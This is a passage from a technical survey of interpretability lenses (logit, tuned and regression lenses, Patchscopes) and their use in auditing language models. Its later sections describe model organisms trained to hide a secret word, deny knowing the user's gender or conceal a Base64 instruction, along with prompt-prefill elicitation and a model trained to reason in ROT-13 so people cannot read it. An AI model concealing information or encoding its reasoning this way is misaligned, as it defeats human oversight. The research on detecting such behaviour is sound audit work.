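The tuned lens's correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, from 0.156 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, to 0.660 on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. It was higher than the logit lens's correlation on eight tasks and lower on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. The difference was largest on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, where the tuned lens's correlation was 0.585 and the logit lens's was -0.340.

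However, a stable answer isn't necessarily correct. The finished model got only 21.4% of the LogiQA questions right, below chance for a four-way choice, but the correlation there was still 0.498. The results therefore link the layer at which an answer becomes stable to the training step at which it does, and relate only indirectly to how hard the answer is to get right.

### Fine-tuned models, weights and deleted layers

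A lens trained on one model also worked on a fine-tuned version, meaning a copy trained further for a particular use. Belrose and colleagues combined the translators they had trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On ordinary text, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On assistant conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. In this pair of models at least, fine-tuning hardly changed the representations that the lens decodes.

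Results for reading weights were less consistent. The researchers passed vectors from the weights of a small Pythia model through the translators and scored how similar in meaning the top tokens were. The tuned lens gave higher scores even to randomly shuffled weights, so the useful comparison is the gap between real and shuffled weights. The researchers concluded that this gap was consistently larger with the tuned lens, but their published averages show a larger gap for only five of the eight ways of reading the weights. In larger models, both lenses seemed to work poorly.

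They also tried to reduce toxic output by switching off the MLP values with the most toxic top tokens. In OPT-125M, switching off 20 values lowered the share of toxic continuations from 50% to 43% when they chose the values with the logit lens, and to 39% with the tuned lens. Perplexity rose only from 27.66 to 27.73 in both cases. In four other models, toxicity did not fall significantly.

The layer-deletion experiment tested the model rather than the lens. Belrose and colleagues replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time, with a step that passes the hidden state on unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial. Earlier researchers had also found the first layer exceptionally important in residual image networks.

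In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found a similar pattern in other models when they deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia. The middle layers tolerated both, though swapping did less damage than deleting. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic. They suggest that the first layer acts as an extension of the starting vectors, so the later layers cannot work properly without it. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

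*Transformer Layers as Painters*, a 2024 paper, gave the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and BERT the weights of the centre layer. This did far more damage than skipping the middle layers, so the layers must perform different functions, even if the model can do without some of them.

Robustness to layer removal also doesn't prove that all layers use the same coordinates. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) found that about half the layers of Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, could be removed with little loss of accuracy, and that GPT-2 small was similarly robust. The paper cautions that this could also happen if groups of layers used different coordinate systems, or if a layer could work with several.

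### Regression from one layer to another

In the same month as the tuned lens, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem posted a similar method. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, also trained a matrix to translate middle hidden states, but they fitted it to later hidden states instead of the model's output. For any two layers l and m, with m later than l, they looked for the matrix A that minimises

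sum of |A h_l − h_m|²

where |x|² is the sum of the squared numbers in x. This is ordinary linear regression. There is no offset, and m can be any later layer. To read a prediction, they set m to the last layer and apply the model's output step to A h_l.

They used 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia to fit the matrices and 3,000 to test them, taking the hidden states at one random position in each. The main models were the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 24-layer BERT. For BERT, they blanked out the token at the chosen position, so the model had to predict it.

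On GPT-2, they checked how often the top token matched the model's final choice. With the regression, it matched 28% to 45% of the time in the early layers. Up to layer 44, the regression's match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of the untranslated states. In 62% to 82% of early-layer readings, the top token was among the model's final ten choices.

On BERT, the difference was even greater in the first ten layers, where untranslated states almost never gave the right token. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a blank, the model's final guesses were months, led by "september". At layer 12, the regression gave years from 2006 to 2010, while the untranslated state gave "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors". Across 50 sentences and all layers, 85.4% of the regression's top-five tokens fitted the context grammatically, compared with 52.8% without translation.

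These results help explain the earlier success in decoding BERT's middle layers. Kao and colleagues had left the input tokens visible, and the output layer mostly reproduced them. When Yom Din and colleagues hid the token, the same kind of direct decoding almost always failed in the early layers. This suggests that much of what Kao and colleagues recovered was information about the input token rather than an early prediction. The comparison is imperfect because decoding had also worked relatively poorly on the larger BERT in the earlier study.

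The matrices worked fairly well on other text. When Yom Din and colleagues swapped matrices fitted on Wikipedia with ones fitted on news articles, the match rate changed by about 1% or less in BERT and fell by 5.5% to 8% in GPT-2, relative to the original rates.

They also tried replacing only one part of each remaining layer with a regression. Replacing attention did less harm than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation, even though the regression could not bring in information from other positions. The model may often have gathered most of the context it needs by the middle of the network, which would also help explain why a tuned lens can do well while reading only one position.

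One practical use is early exit. Yom Din and colleagues let 24-layer models stop as soon as the most likely token was sufficiently far ahead of the second most likely. While still matching the full model's choice 95% of the time, GPT-2 could skip an average of 3.3 layers with the regression and 1.4 without it. BERT could skip 4.8 with it and 3.5 without.

Larger models need much larger matrices. Seshadri (2024) calculated in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* that Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini would need over 292 million extra parameters for matrices from every layer to the last. A compressed version used 97% fewer and still beat direct reading in roughly the first half of the network, but it was less accurate than the full matrices.

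### Matching states or matching predictions

The two methods differ mainly in which errors they penalise. Regression treats every number in the hidden state alike, while the tuned lens's loss counts an error only if it changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose the toy model's final state is (2, 1), and two translations miss it by the same amount:

| Translation | Squared error | Top token | KL divergence of the model's prediction from the reading |
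|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2 | cat (0.73) | 0.01 bits |
| (1, 2) | 2 | dog (0.73) | 0.66 bits |

Regression gives both the same loss, but the tuned lens's loss is much lower for the first, which gives nearly the same prediction as the model. Outlier dimensions make the problem worse in real models. A dimension that varies ten times as much as the others can contribute a hundred times as much squared error, whether or not it affects the next token.

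*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows in practice that a lens can improve on one of the two goals without improving on the other. It tested a restricted lens that can rescale each number in the hidden state but cannot rotate the state. The paper measured the gain from translation as a reduction in squared error, but the readings were slightly less readable than the logit lens's in four of six models.

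Matching predictions has a drawback too, because very different matrices can produce nearly the same probabilities. Pettyjohn and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. When they compressed a trained translator to their smaller format, its KL divergence at the last layer rose by 54%, but a translator they trained in that format from the start came within 7% of the original. The matrix in a tuned lens is therefore one of many that would work, and it may not show how the model converts one layer's representation into another's.

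With regression, researchers can check a translated state directly against the real one, and they can translate into a middle layer as well as the last. Yom Din and colleagues point out that regression also needs much less computing. The tuned lens has the more suitable objective for reading predictions, but that does not guarantee better readings in practice. Neither paper compared the methods on the same model. Belrose and colleagues mainly report perplexity, while Yom Din and colleagues mainly report how often the top tokens match.

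## What later studies read through these lenses, and what the readings prove, 2023 to 2026

Yom Din and colleagues use matrices to map a hidden state to a later layer's state at the same position. From 2023, researchers used lenses to study not only the next word but also what the model will write several tokens later, which language it works in, and whether its hidden states encode a correct answer that it doesn't output.

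### Later tokens in a single hidden state

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New", then "York". It might compute "York" only after producing "New", or the hidden state at "in" might already contain the whole name. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested this by predicting GPT-J's next four tokens from the hidden state at one position and one layer.

They compared four methods. The first two are linear maps, trained separately for each layer and distance. One predicts the final hidden state at the later position, which the unembedding then decodes, and the other predicts token scores directly. The third method runs GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaces the hidden state at the prompt's last position with the one from the original text. If the model then continues with "New York", the transplanted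 state must have carried some of that information. The fourth does the same, but replaces the words of the prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the right continuation.

Pal and colleagues tested 1,000 positions, all from text where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The table gives the percentage of positions where each method's top token at the best layer matched the model's own.

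| Method | Next token | One token later | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to token scores | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

For later tokens, the trained prompt worked best in the middle layers, where it was more than twice as accurate as a baseline that used only statistics on which tokens tend to follow each other.

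The two prompt methods, however, have an advantage over the linear maps. Before testing for "City", the researchers add the model's real outputs, "New" and "York", after the transplanted state. The model can then predict "City" mostly from those two words. This probably explains why the fixed prompt gets better with distance while the linear maps, which use only the hidden state, get worse. The linear maps are therefore the cleaner measure of how much information a state contains about later tokens. They show that it contains some, but that the amount falls quickly with distance. Even a linear map can add information of its own, since it can learn that a state predicting "New" often leads to "York".

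### Having the model describe a hidden state

A lens ranks single tokens, which is a poor way to describe a state that represents, for example, a particular princess. Researchers at Google and in academia addressed this limit in 2024 with Patchscopes, which has the model put the state into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats Patchscopes separately from the lenses, as a way of using the language model to explain its own intermediate representations.

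The procedure resembles the transplants in *Future Lens*. A researcher runs the model on a text and copies the hidden state at one position and layer. The researcher then writes a second prompt that sets up a pattern of descriptions, such as "Paris: a city in France. Oxygen: a gas in the air. x", and replaces the hidden state at "x" with the copied one. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the state represents. If the state comes from "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model might describe a country when the state is from an early layer and a person when it is from a later one.

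The researcher can choose which layer receives the copied state, and can transform the state first. Inserting it after the last layer leaves only the final normalisation and the unembedding, which gives the ordinary logit lens. Applying a trained affine map to the state before inserting it there gives the tuned lens. If the state is inserted earlier, the model has more layers to process it.

Those extra layers also make the result harder to interpret. If the state represents Diana, the model may add the year of her wedding from its training, whether or not the state contained it. A state from a middle layer may also mean something different when inserted at an early one. Running the same prompt with a state from an unrelated text shows how much of the description comes from the prompt alone, but it doesn't separate what the state contained from what the model added.

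### English in the middle layers

In 2024, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 while it repeated or translated single words in languages other than English. In the middle layers, the hidden states were closer to the English tokens than to those of the output language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether this also happens with ordinary text.

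They gave Llama 3 the openings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. At each layer, they compared the probabilities the lens gave to the next Chinese token and to its English translation. In the early layers, neither was above chance. After layer 17, the English token was substantially more likely, and it remained so until layer 31, close to the output.

Wu and colleagues then added up the lens's probabilities by language, estimating from a large collection of texts how strongly each token points to each language. When Llama processed Chinese text, English dominated its middle layers. The reverse happened in Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, where Chinese dominated the middle layers on English text. The language that dominates the middle layers therefore seems to depend on the training data.

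For BLOOM, whose training data is more evenly divided, they found no dominant language, and the top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, so this could be a failure of the lens. Comparing hidden states directly, without the lens, gave a clearer result. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers, and this held for BLOOM too.

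They found a similar pattern in arithmetic. When Llama 3 completed expressions like "5=2+", the lens gave "three" and "3" similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which "3" became more probable.

English tokens in the lens's readings don't prove that Llama thinks in English and translates at the end. The lens can only map a state to tokens from the vocabulary, and an English token may simply be the closest match for an idea that belongs to no language. Suppose that, in a toy model, the first number of a hidden state stands for the idea of a cat and the second for writing in Spanish. The row of W_U for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "gato" is (0.6, 0.8).

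| State | Logit of "cat" | Logit of "gato" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), before the model chooses a language | 2 | 1.2 | cat (0.69) |
| (2, 2), after a later layer adds Spanish | 2 | 2.8 | gato (0.69) |

The lens gives an English word for the first state even though nothing in the state says "English".

Wu and colleagues also used English words to alter the middle states and found that this changed the output for other kinds of input in predictable ways. This shows that the model uses the shared directions, but not that those directions are English, because the toy model would respond the same way. Adding the row for "cat" to the toy model's middle state would raise the final logit of "gato" from 2.8 to 3.4.

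Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, asked a similar question about scripts. They had Llama and Aya models rewrite Malayalam words in five other non-Latin scripts. They then counted how often, in the last ten layers, the logit lens's top prediction had a probability above 0.1 and was a piece of the word in Latin letters. They found such pieces for all five scripts. When Llama 2 rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the lens gave "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appeared.

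Gurgurov and colleagues treat these readings as a sign of what one can decode, not as direct causal evidence, so they also intervened. They gave Llama 3.1 Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the outputs of five late attention heads with the outputs from the same prompts in Devanagari. When they did this at every step, the model answered all 70 prompts in Devanagari. Replacing the outputs of five random heads never had this effect. The reverse replacement, from Devanagari to Latin, worked for 77% of the prompts. When they switched off the ten most influential heads, 20% of the answers that should have been in Devanagari came out in Latin letters, but no answers changed in the other direction.

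Latin script therefore looks like the model's default, with a few late heads switching the output to another script. This fits the toy model, in which a late layer adds the choice of language. But the experiment tests how the model chooses a script, not whether it uses "ka" as a step towards the Devanagari character. To test that, a researcher could replace the direction for "ka" in a middle state with the direction for another syllable and see whether the Devanagari output changes to match.

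### Letter counts that don't reach the output

Small language models are bad at counting the letters in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that the models often compute the right number but suppress it in their last layers. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with up to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the right answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

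Linear probes did much better. From the hidden state at the word's last token, they recovered the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers, even for words that were not in their training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, the probes' accuracy on one Qwen model stayed below 80%, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two positions.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the models had answered incorrectly. At each layer, they measured

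gap = probability of the model's eventual answer − probability of the correct answer

The gap widened most at the final layer, which raised the probability of Qwen's usual answer by about 30 percentage points and of Llama's by about 7. In the smaller Qwen model, the researchers attributed 9 points of suppression to the last attention step, 8 to the last MLP and 4 to the MLP before it.

These figures do not show that the model first favours the correct answer and then rejects it. When the model answers a prompt wrongly, the gap must be positive at the last layer, because the model's answer is by definition the more likely one. If an early layer gives both numbers a probability of 0.02 and the last layer gives the wrong one 0.5 and the correct one 0.2, the gap grows from 0 to 0.3 even though the correct answer has become ten times more likely. Halawi and colleagues had stronger evidence in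 their study of false examples, because the lens's readings became less accurate in the late layers and removing certain attention heads improved the model's answers.

Datta and colleagues also copied hidden states from one prompt into a run on an altered prompt, a method they describe as less precise than the lens for finding suppression. They found that one head in the last layer of the smaller Qwen model consistently worked against the correct answer. A more direct test would be to switch off the late components and see whether the models count better. The probes do show that the count is present at the word itself, so the models fail to use a count that is available to them. It is less clear whether they ever turn it into an answer.

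### Information that the answer does not need

A probe or a lens can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. In the Apple study *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information remains in lens readings. They showed models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to recover details of the picture from the hidden states, from the tuned lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, or from the model's final logits.

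The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images. The first two columns show how accurately the probes predicted the colour and size of the object in question. The last column shows their average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe received | Colour | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
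| Tuned lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at all layers | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| The same number of final logits as lens scores | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |

The lens scores for just two words contain a good deal of information about the object's size, even when the question doesn't mention size and the answer doesn't depend on it. They also contain some information about the other objects. A rise in the score for "Yes" from one layer to the next can therefore reflect more than a change in how likely the answer is. An equally large set of final logits contained about as much information, so the effect is not specific to lenses.

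Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that such results show which information is available, not whether the model uses it. One could test whether the model uses size by taking its state for a large sphere and replacing the size information with that of a small one. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't using size to produce it.

Users of the lens can reply, as Halawi and colleagues did, that it reads only the directions from which the model produces its output. Causal basis extraction partly supports this defence, but the Apple results show that even the output directions carry information unrelated to the answer. The defence works better for a narrow claim, such as "this state favours 'Yes' over 'No'", than for a claim about why the state favours it.

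### Detecting a concept and naming it

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a layer is doing nothing because its readings make no sense. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* tests how often that conclusion would be wrong, using a model trained so that researchers can tell what its parts respond to. In each feed-forward layer, the model computes many numbers between 0 and 1, called operands, and combines them in pairs. One kind of unit is active when both operands are high, and the other when the first is high and the second is low. Training pushes each operand towards 0 or 1 but keeps it varying with the text, so that it works like a switch for some feature.

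By the paper's criteria, 78% of the operands are clean detectors, meaning that each has more than half of its values within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and responds differently to different texts. But when the logit lens is used to decode what the feed-forward units write, only 38.7% of the units fall into a recognisable category of words. The model can therefore detect something reliably without writing anything that the lens decodes into such a category.

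Some of this is due to the logit lens itself. When names from the tuned lens also count, the share rises to 65.3%, and in one middle layer it rises from 15% to 73%. The added units were writing something nameable in a form that the logit lens misreads. The comparison slightly favors the tuned lens, since a unit counts if either lens can name it and so gets two chances.

About 35% of the units remain unnamed with either lens. The paper's list has only seven categories, so a longer list might reduce that share. The short list less easily explains the final layer, where only about 10% of units are nameable although the layer's states need almost no translation. The paper suggests that these units make small adjustments to many tokens instead of promoting a few.

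A researcher can test whether the model uses something a lens can't decode by removing it. Removing any one unit of the "both A and B" kind had almost no effect on the model's predictions, but removing all of them raised its loss by 0.65 nats per token. In the deep layers, much of this effect came from patterns spread over many units. One of the clearest patterns is spread over 21 units and responds to the boundaries between clauses and sentences. Although it decodes to no particular token, removing it has a small but real effect.

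The paper's editing experiments also suggest that the token a lens would show is not always the form in which the model uses a concept. To make the model continue as if a text had mentioned France, the researcher added the average difference between hidden states with and without "France" in the context. This brought the model's predictions closer to those it makes when the text does mention France, reducing the KL divergence from 0.77 to 0.45. Adding the embedding of the token "France" instead gave divergences of 13 to 30, because it mostly made the model output "France". The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the embedding was added at a later layer, which left fewer layers to process it. All these results come from a single training run of a model with 125 million parameters, far smaller than the models in commercial use.

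Nostalgebraist had warned from the start that the lens shows only part of what is in a hidden state. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used that warning as a test passage in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. Text embeddings represent a whole text as one vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. When they decoded the passage's vectors from three language models, the top tokens were mostly common words unrelated to its content. They traced these words to the directions of W_U with the largest and smallest singular values. Filtering out those directions improved the models' results on a standard set of embedding tests by up to 14.1% with no further training, so the vectors already contained useful information about meaning that the top tokens did not show.

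For this reason, careful users of the logit lens limit how they use it. Gurgurov and colleagues read only the last ten layers, where the pieces of words were legible. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared the scores of two specific tokens instead of relying on the top guess. Even with these precautions, an unreadable layer is not evidence that the layer contains no information. Replacing its state with one from another text shows whether it carries anything that affects the output.

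### What a trained lens may add

A trained lens solves some of these problems, but its translator may supply an answer that the layer does not yet contain. The tests by Belrose and colleagues change the middle state, so they cannot rule this out, as the earlier rotation example showed.

A better test would leave the middle state alone and change a later layer. Suppose a model is given "The capital of France is", a middle layer holds "capital" and "France", and a later MLP supplies "Paris". A researcher could edit that MLP to supply "Lyon" instead. If the model then answers "Lyon" while the lens on the middle layer still shows "Paris", the name came from the translator. If the middle layer already held "Paris", editing the MLP should make little difference to the model's answer.

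In an example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, the model is given "It was the best of times, it was the" and answers "worst". With the logit lens, words related to this answer appear only in the last three of the 12 layers. With the tuned lens, "worst" appears about six layers earlier, as the fifth-ranked token of one feed-forward reading, and two layers later "opposite" ranks first. The paper interprets this as a sign that the middle layers are working out an antonym. "Opposite" is better evidence for that than "worst", because a lens trained to predict the output might have guessed "worst" but had little reason to produce "opposite". Some of the tuned readings also come from positions chosen because they looked most relevant, which exaggerates the contrast between the two lenses.

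Defenders of trained lenses can reply that a single affine map can't look up facts as freely as a stack of MLPs can. Translators also usually learn from general text rather than from the task under study. Fedzechkina and colleagues, for instance, trained their lenses on ordinary writing and then applied them to questions about pictures, so the translators could not have learned which pictures go with "Yes". This makes it less likely that a translator is supplying the answer itself, though it could still have learned a common fact such as the capital of France. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026, builds its map from the model's own derivatives instead of fitting it to the model's predictions.

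How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose. To claim that a model has found an answer by layer 10, a researcher has to show that the answer is already in the model's state and isn't supplied by the lens. Someone auditing a model for hidden behaviour can start with weaker evidence, because even a lens that predicts an answer the model hasn't yet reached may point to something worth testing in other ways.

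## Lenses in laboratory tools and model audits, 2023 to 2026

Researchers at AI companies first applied lens-type readings to larger models to find out which parts of a model produce its visible answers, and only later to look for hidden behaviour.

### Attribution in larger models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (July 2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the methods that had explained GPT-2 small would also work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave Chinchilla multiple-choice questions and traced how it produces the letter of the right answer. Direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit among the model's components, still worked at this size and narrowed the search to a small set of attention heads and MLPs.

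Explaining what these components do was harder. Some of the heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and seem to find it partly by its position in the list of options. This explanation worked for ordinary answer labels, but only partly for random labels.

Another Google DeepMind team found that attribution scores often don't match the effect of removing a layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, also from July 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues decoded each layer's output through the unembedding to see how much it raised the logit of the model's answer. They then replaced that output and measured how far the logit fell. The two measurements differed because when the researchers knocked out one attention layer, a later one changed its output and made up for part of the loss. They named this effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace a lost one. They also found that late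 MLPs tend to lower the logit of the most likely token.

The following example shows how both effects can hide a component's importance. The numbers are the amounts that three components add to the logit of "cat".

| Component | Normal run | After removing head A |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0 | 1.2 |
| Late MLP | -1 | -0.6 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 |

Head A has an attribution of 2, but removing the head lowers the total by only 0.4. Both numbers are correct, because the first measures what the head wrote in this run and the second measures how much the model depends on the head.

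Wang and colleagues had already seen this kind of self-repair among the attention heads of GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* found it for whole attention layers, and in models trained without dropout. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, would have been an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

### Feature labels and viewers

Anthropic's researchers apply the unembedding to the features that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states. They multiply each feature's direction by each token's row of W_U to rank the tokens the feature promotes, as Geva and colleagues had done with MLP values. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic listed these tokens for each feature, next to the texts that activate it most strongly. Their model had only one layer, so a feature could affect the output only through the unembedding,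 and the list described its whole effect. In a deeper model, the list omits the feature's effects through later layers.

The texts a feature responds to and the words it promotes can suggest different labels. A feature may respond to texts about Texas, for example, while promoting the word "Austin". In Anthropic's 2025 work tracing the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers named some features for their output rather than their input, such as "say a capital". This is the closest the lens's central step has come to routine use, because the researchers apply it to features in general rather than in a single experiment.

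Meta's LM Transparency Tool, which Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues released in 2024, builds the lens into an interactive viewer. It draws the most important routes information takes from the input to a prediction, and users can trace them down to single attention heads and MLP neurons. Users can also decode hidden states and component updates into tokens. Elena Voita, who led the 2019 study of how information about the current token gives way to information about the next one, co-authored the tool. It is open source and works on open models, so its release is evidence of research at Meta but not of routine checks on its products.

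A citation or description is even weaker evidence that an organisation relies on the lenses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whose authors include researchers at Anthropic and EleutherAI, has a section each on the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. This shows that the lenses are standard material for a survey, but it doesn't establish that either organisation relies on them.

### Guessing a planted secret

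An auditor looking for hidden behaviour does not know the right answer in advance. To find out which methods would help, researchers plant a secret in a model and test whether an auditor can recover it. They call the altered model a model organism. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, with advisers from Anthropic among others.

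One kind of model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, is trained to give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever saying it. The word does not appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. Another version of Gemma 2 answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The last model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, follows an extra instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but refuses to reveal the instruction.

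The auditor, a smaller language model, received one prompt and reply, together with the top tokens that the logit lens had decoded from a middle layer. Depending on the task, it guessed the secret word once, chose between two genders, or made five guesses at the encoded instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each of the five guesses was in meaning to the instruction, and only the best one counted.

Cywiński and colleagues compared the lens with two other ways of reading the same layer. One ranks tokens by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the hidden state, without the final normalisation or the unembedding. The other selects the most informative features of a sparse autoencoder and gives the auditor either the tokens closest to each feature or a written description of it. The table shows the scores, out of 100, on ordinary prompts such as requests for a hint.

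| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Plus logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Plus tokens with similar embeddings | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| Plus autoencoder features, as tokens | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |
| Plus autoencoder features, as descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |

Lens tokens from the altered model doubled the auditor's success rate at identifying the secret word. When the tokens came from the original Gemma, which had no secret, the rate fell to 19.4%, well below the rate with no tokens. So the tokens helped because they reflected what the altered model had learned, and irrelevant tokens misled the auditor.

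On the encoded instruction, the lens made the auditor less successful, and comparing embeddings directly worked much better. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's summary that its lens and autoencoder methods consistently raise the auditor's success. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that comparing embeddings can show concepts active at the current position, whereas the logit lens shows predictions of the next token. The lens may therefore miss an instruction that the model is following but is not about to write.

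As labels for autoencoder features, tokens worked better than descriptions for the secret word and the instruction, but much worse for gender, where a description can name a broad property directly.

The ranking changed when the prompts demanded the secret outright. With these prompts, the researchers also tried black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. They started the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message instead of its own.

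| Method | Secret word | Encoded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens with similar embeddings | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Autoencoder features, as tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Autoencoder features, as descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Starting the model's reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Writing as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

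No method reliably recovered the secret word. A model can refuse to answer without representing the word internally, in which case a lens can find little in the hidden states. The black-box methods also failed, probably because training had strongly suppressed that English token, but they did better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

For the other two secrets, the black-box methods, which need no access to the model's hidden states, beat every internal method. In every test, the auditor knew what sort of secret to look for, and sometimes had only two options to choose from. These scores are therefore little evidence of how well the methods would work in an audit where nobody knows whether there is a secret.

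### Reading encoded reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it. Researchers worry that future models might reason in a form people cannot read. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether the logit lens could help in that case. Fang was at the interpretability company Goodfire and Marks at Anthropic.

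They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had derived from Llama, to reason in ROT-13 and answer in English. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". One of the 50 test questions asked for the capital of the first American female astronaut's home state, which requires the model to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly, so it could still reason fairly well in ROT-13.

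For each word in the encoded reasoning, Fang and Marks measured the probability that the lens's token was the English version of that word. This probability peaked around layer 58 of 80. They then built a pipeline to recover whole transcripts without the key to the code. It takes the top token at each position, drops repetitions and uses a small Llama model to turn the result into readable English. A larger Llama model grades how similar this text is to the real reasoning on a scale from 0 to 10.

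Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the scores of layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but keeping only the tokens the lens scored highly helped more. In one example, the filtered tokens included "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born", followed later by "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany". The Llama model that wrote the readable version could have supplied some facts from its own training, but in this case the essential ones were already in the lens's output.

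A concept could be detected in the model's hidden states many layers before the lens made its name readable. To make a detector for Sally Ride, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of a short text containing her name and subtracted the states for random words. They then looked for similar states in the encoded reasoning. Such detectors distinguished relevant passages from random ones best at around layer 20, while the lens's transcript from layer 40 was still mostly nonsense.

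The result may not extend to codes that a model develops on its own. Fang and Marks trained their model on the original model's English reasoning translated into ROT-13, so the easiest solution may have been to keep the reasoning in English and encode each word in the last layers. Wu and colleagues' finding that English dominates the middle layers of Llama 3 on Chinese text fits this explanation. ROT-13 also matches English letter for letter, and anyone who recognises it can decode the text without a lens. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers without prescribing how it reasons, might produce a code that corresponds less closely to English words.

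Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it out. Huginn, an experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its hidden states through the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues tracked the ranks of intermediate and final results while Huginn did arithmetic. They used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which includes the model's closing layers in the decoder, much as nostalgebraist's extended lens had included the last layer. They found only limited evidence of step-by-step reasoning. However, their ability to read a state depended heavily on its place in the repeated block and on the lens, so the lenses could have failed to decode steps that were present.

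### An agent with a choice of tools

In these studies, the researchers chose the prompts and passed the lens's output straight to the auditor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools also help an agent that runs its own investigation. The team included Anthropic fellows and staff.

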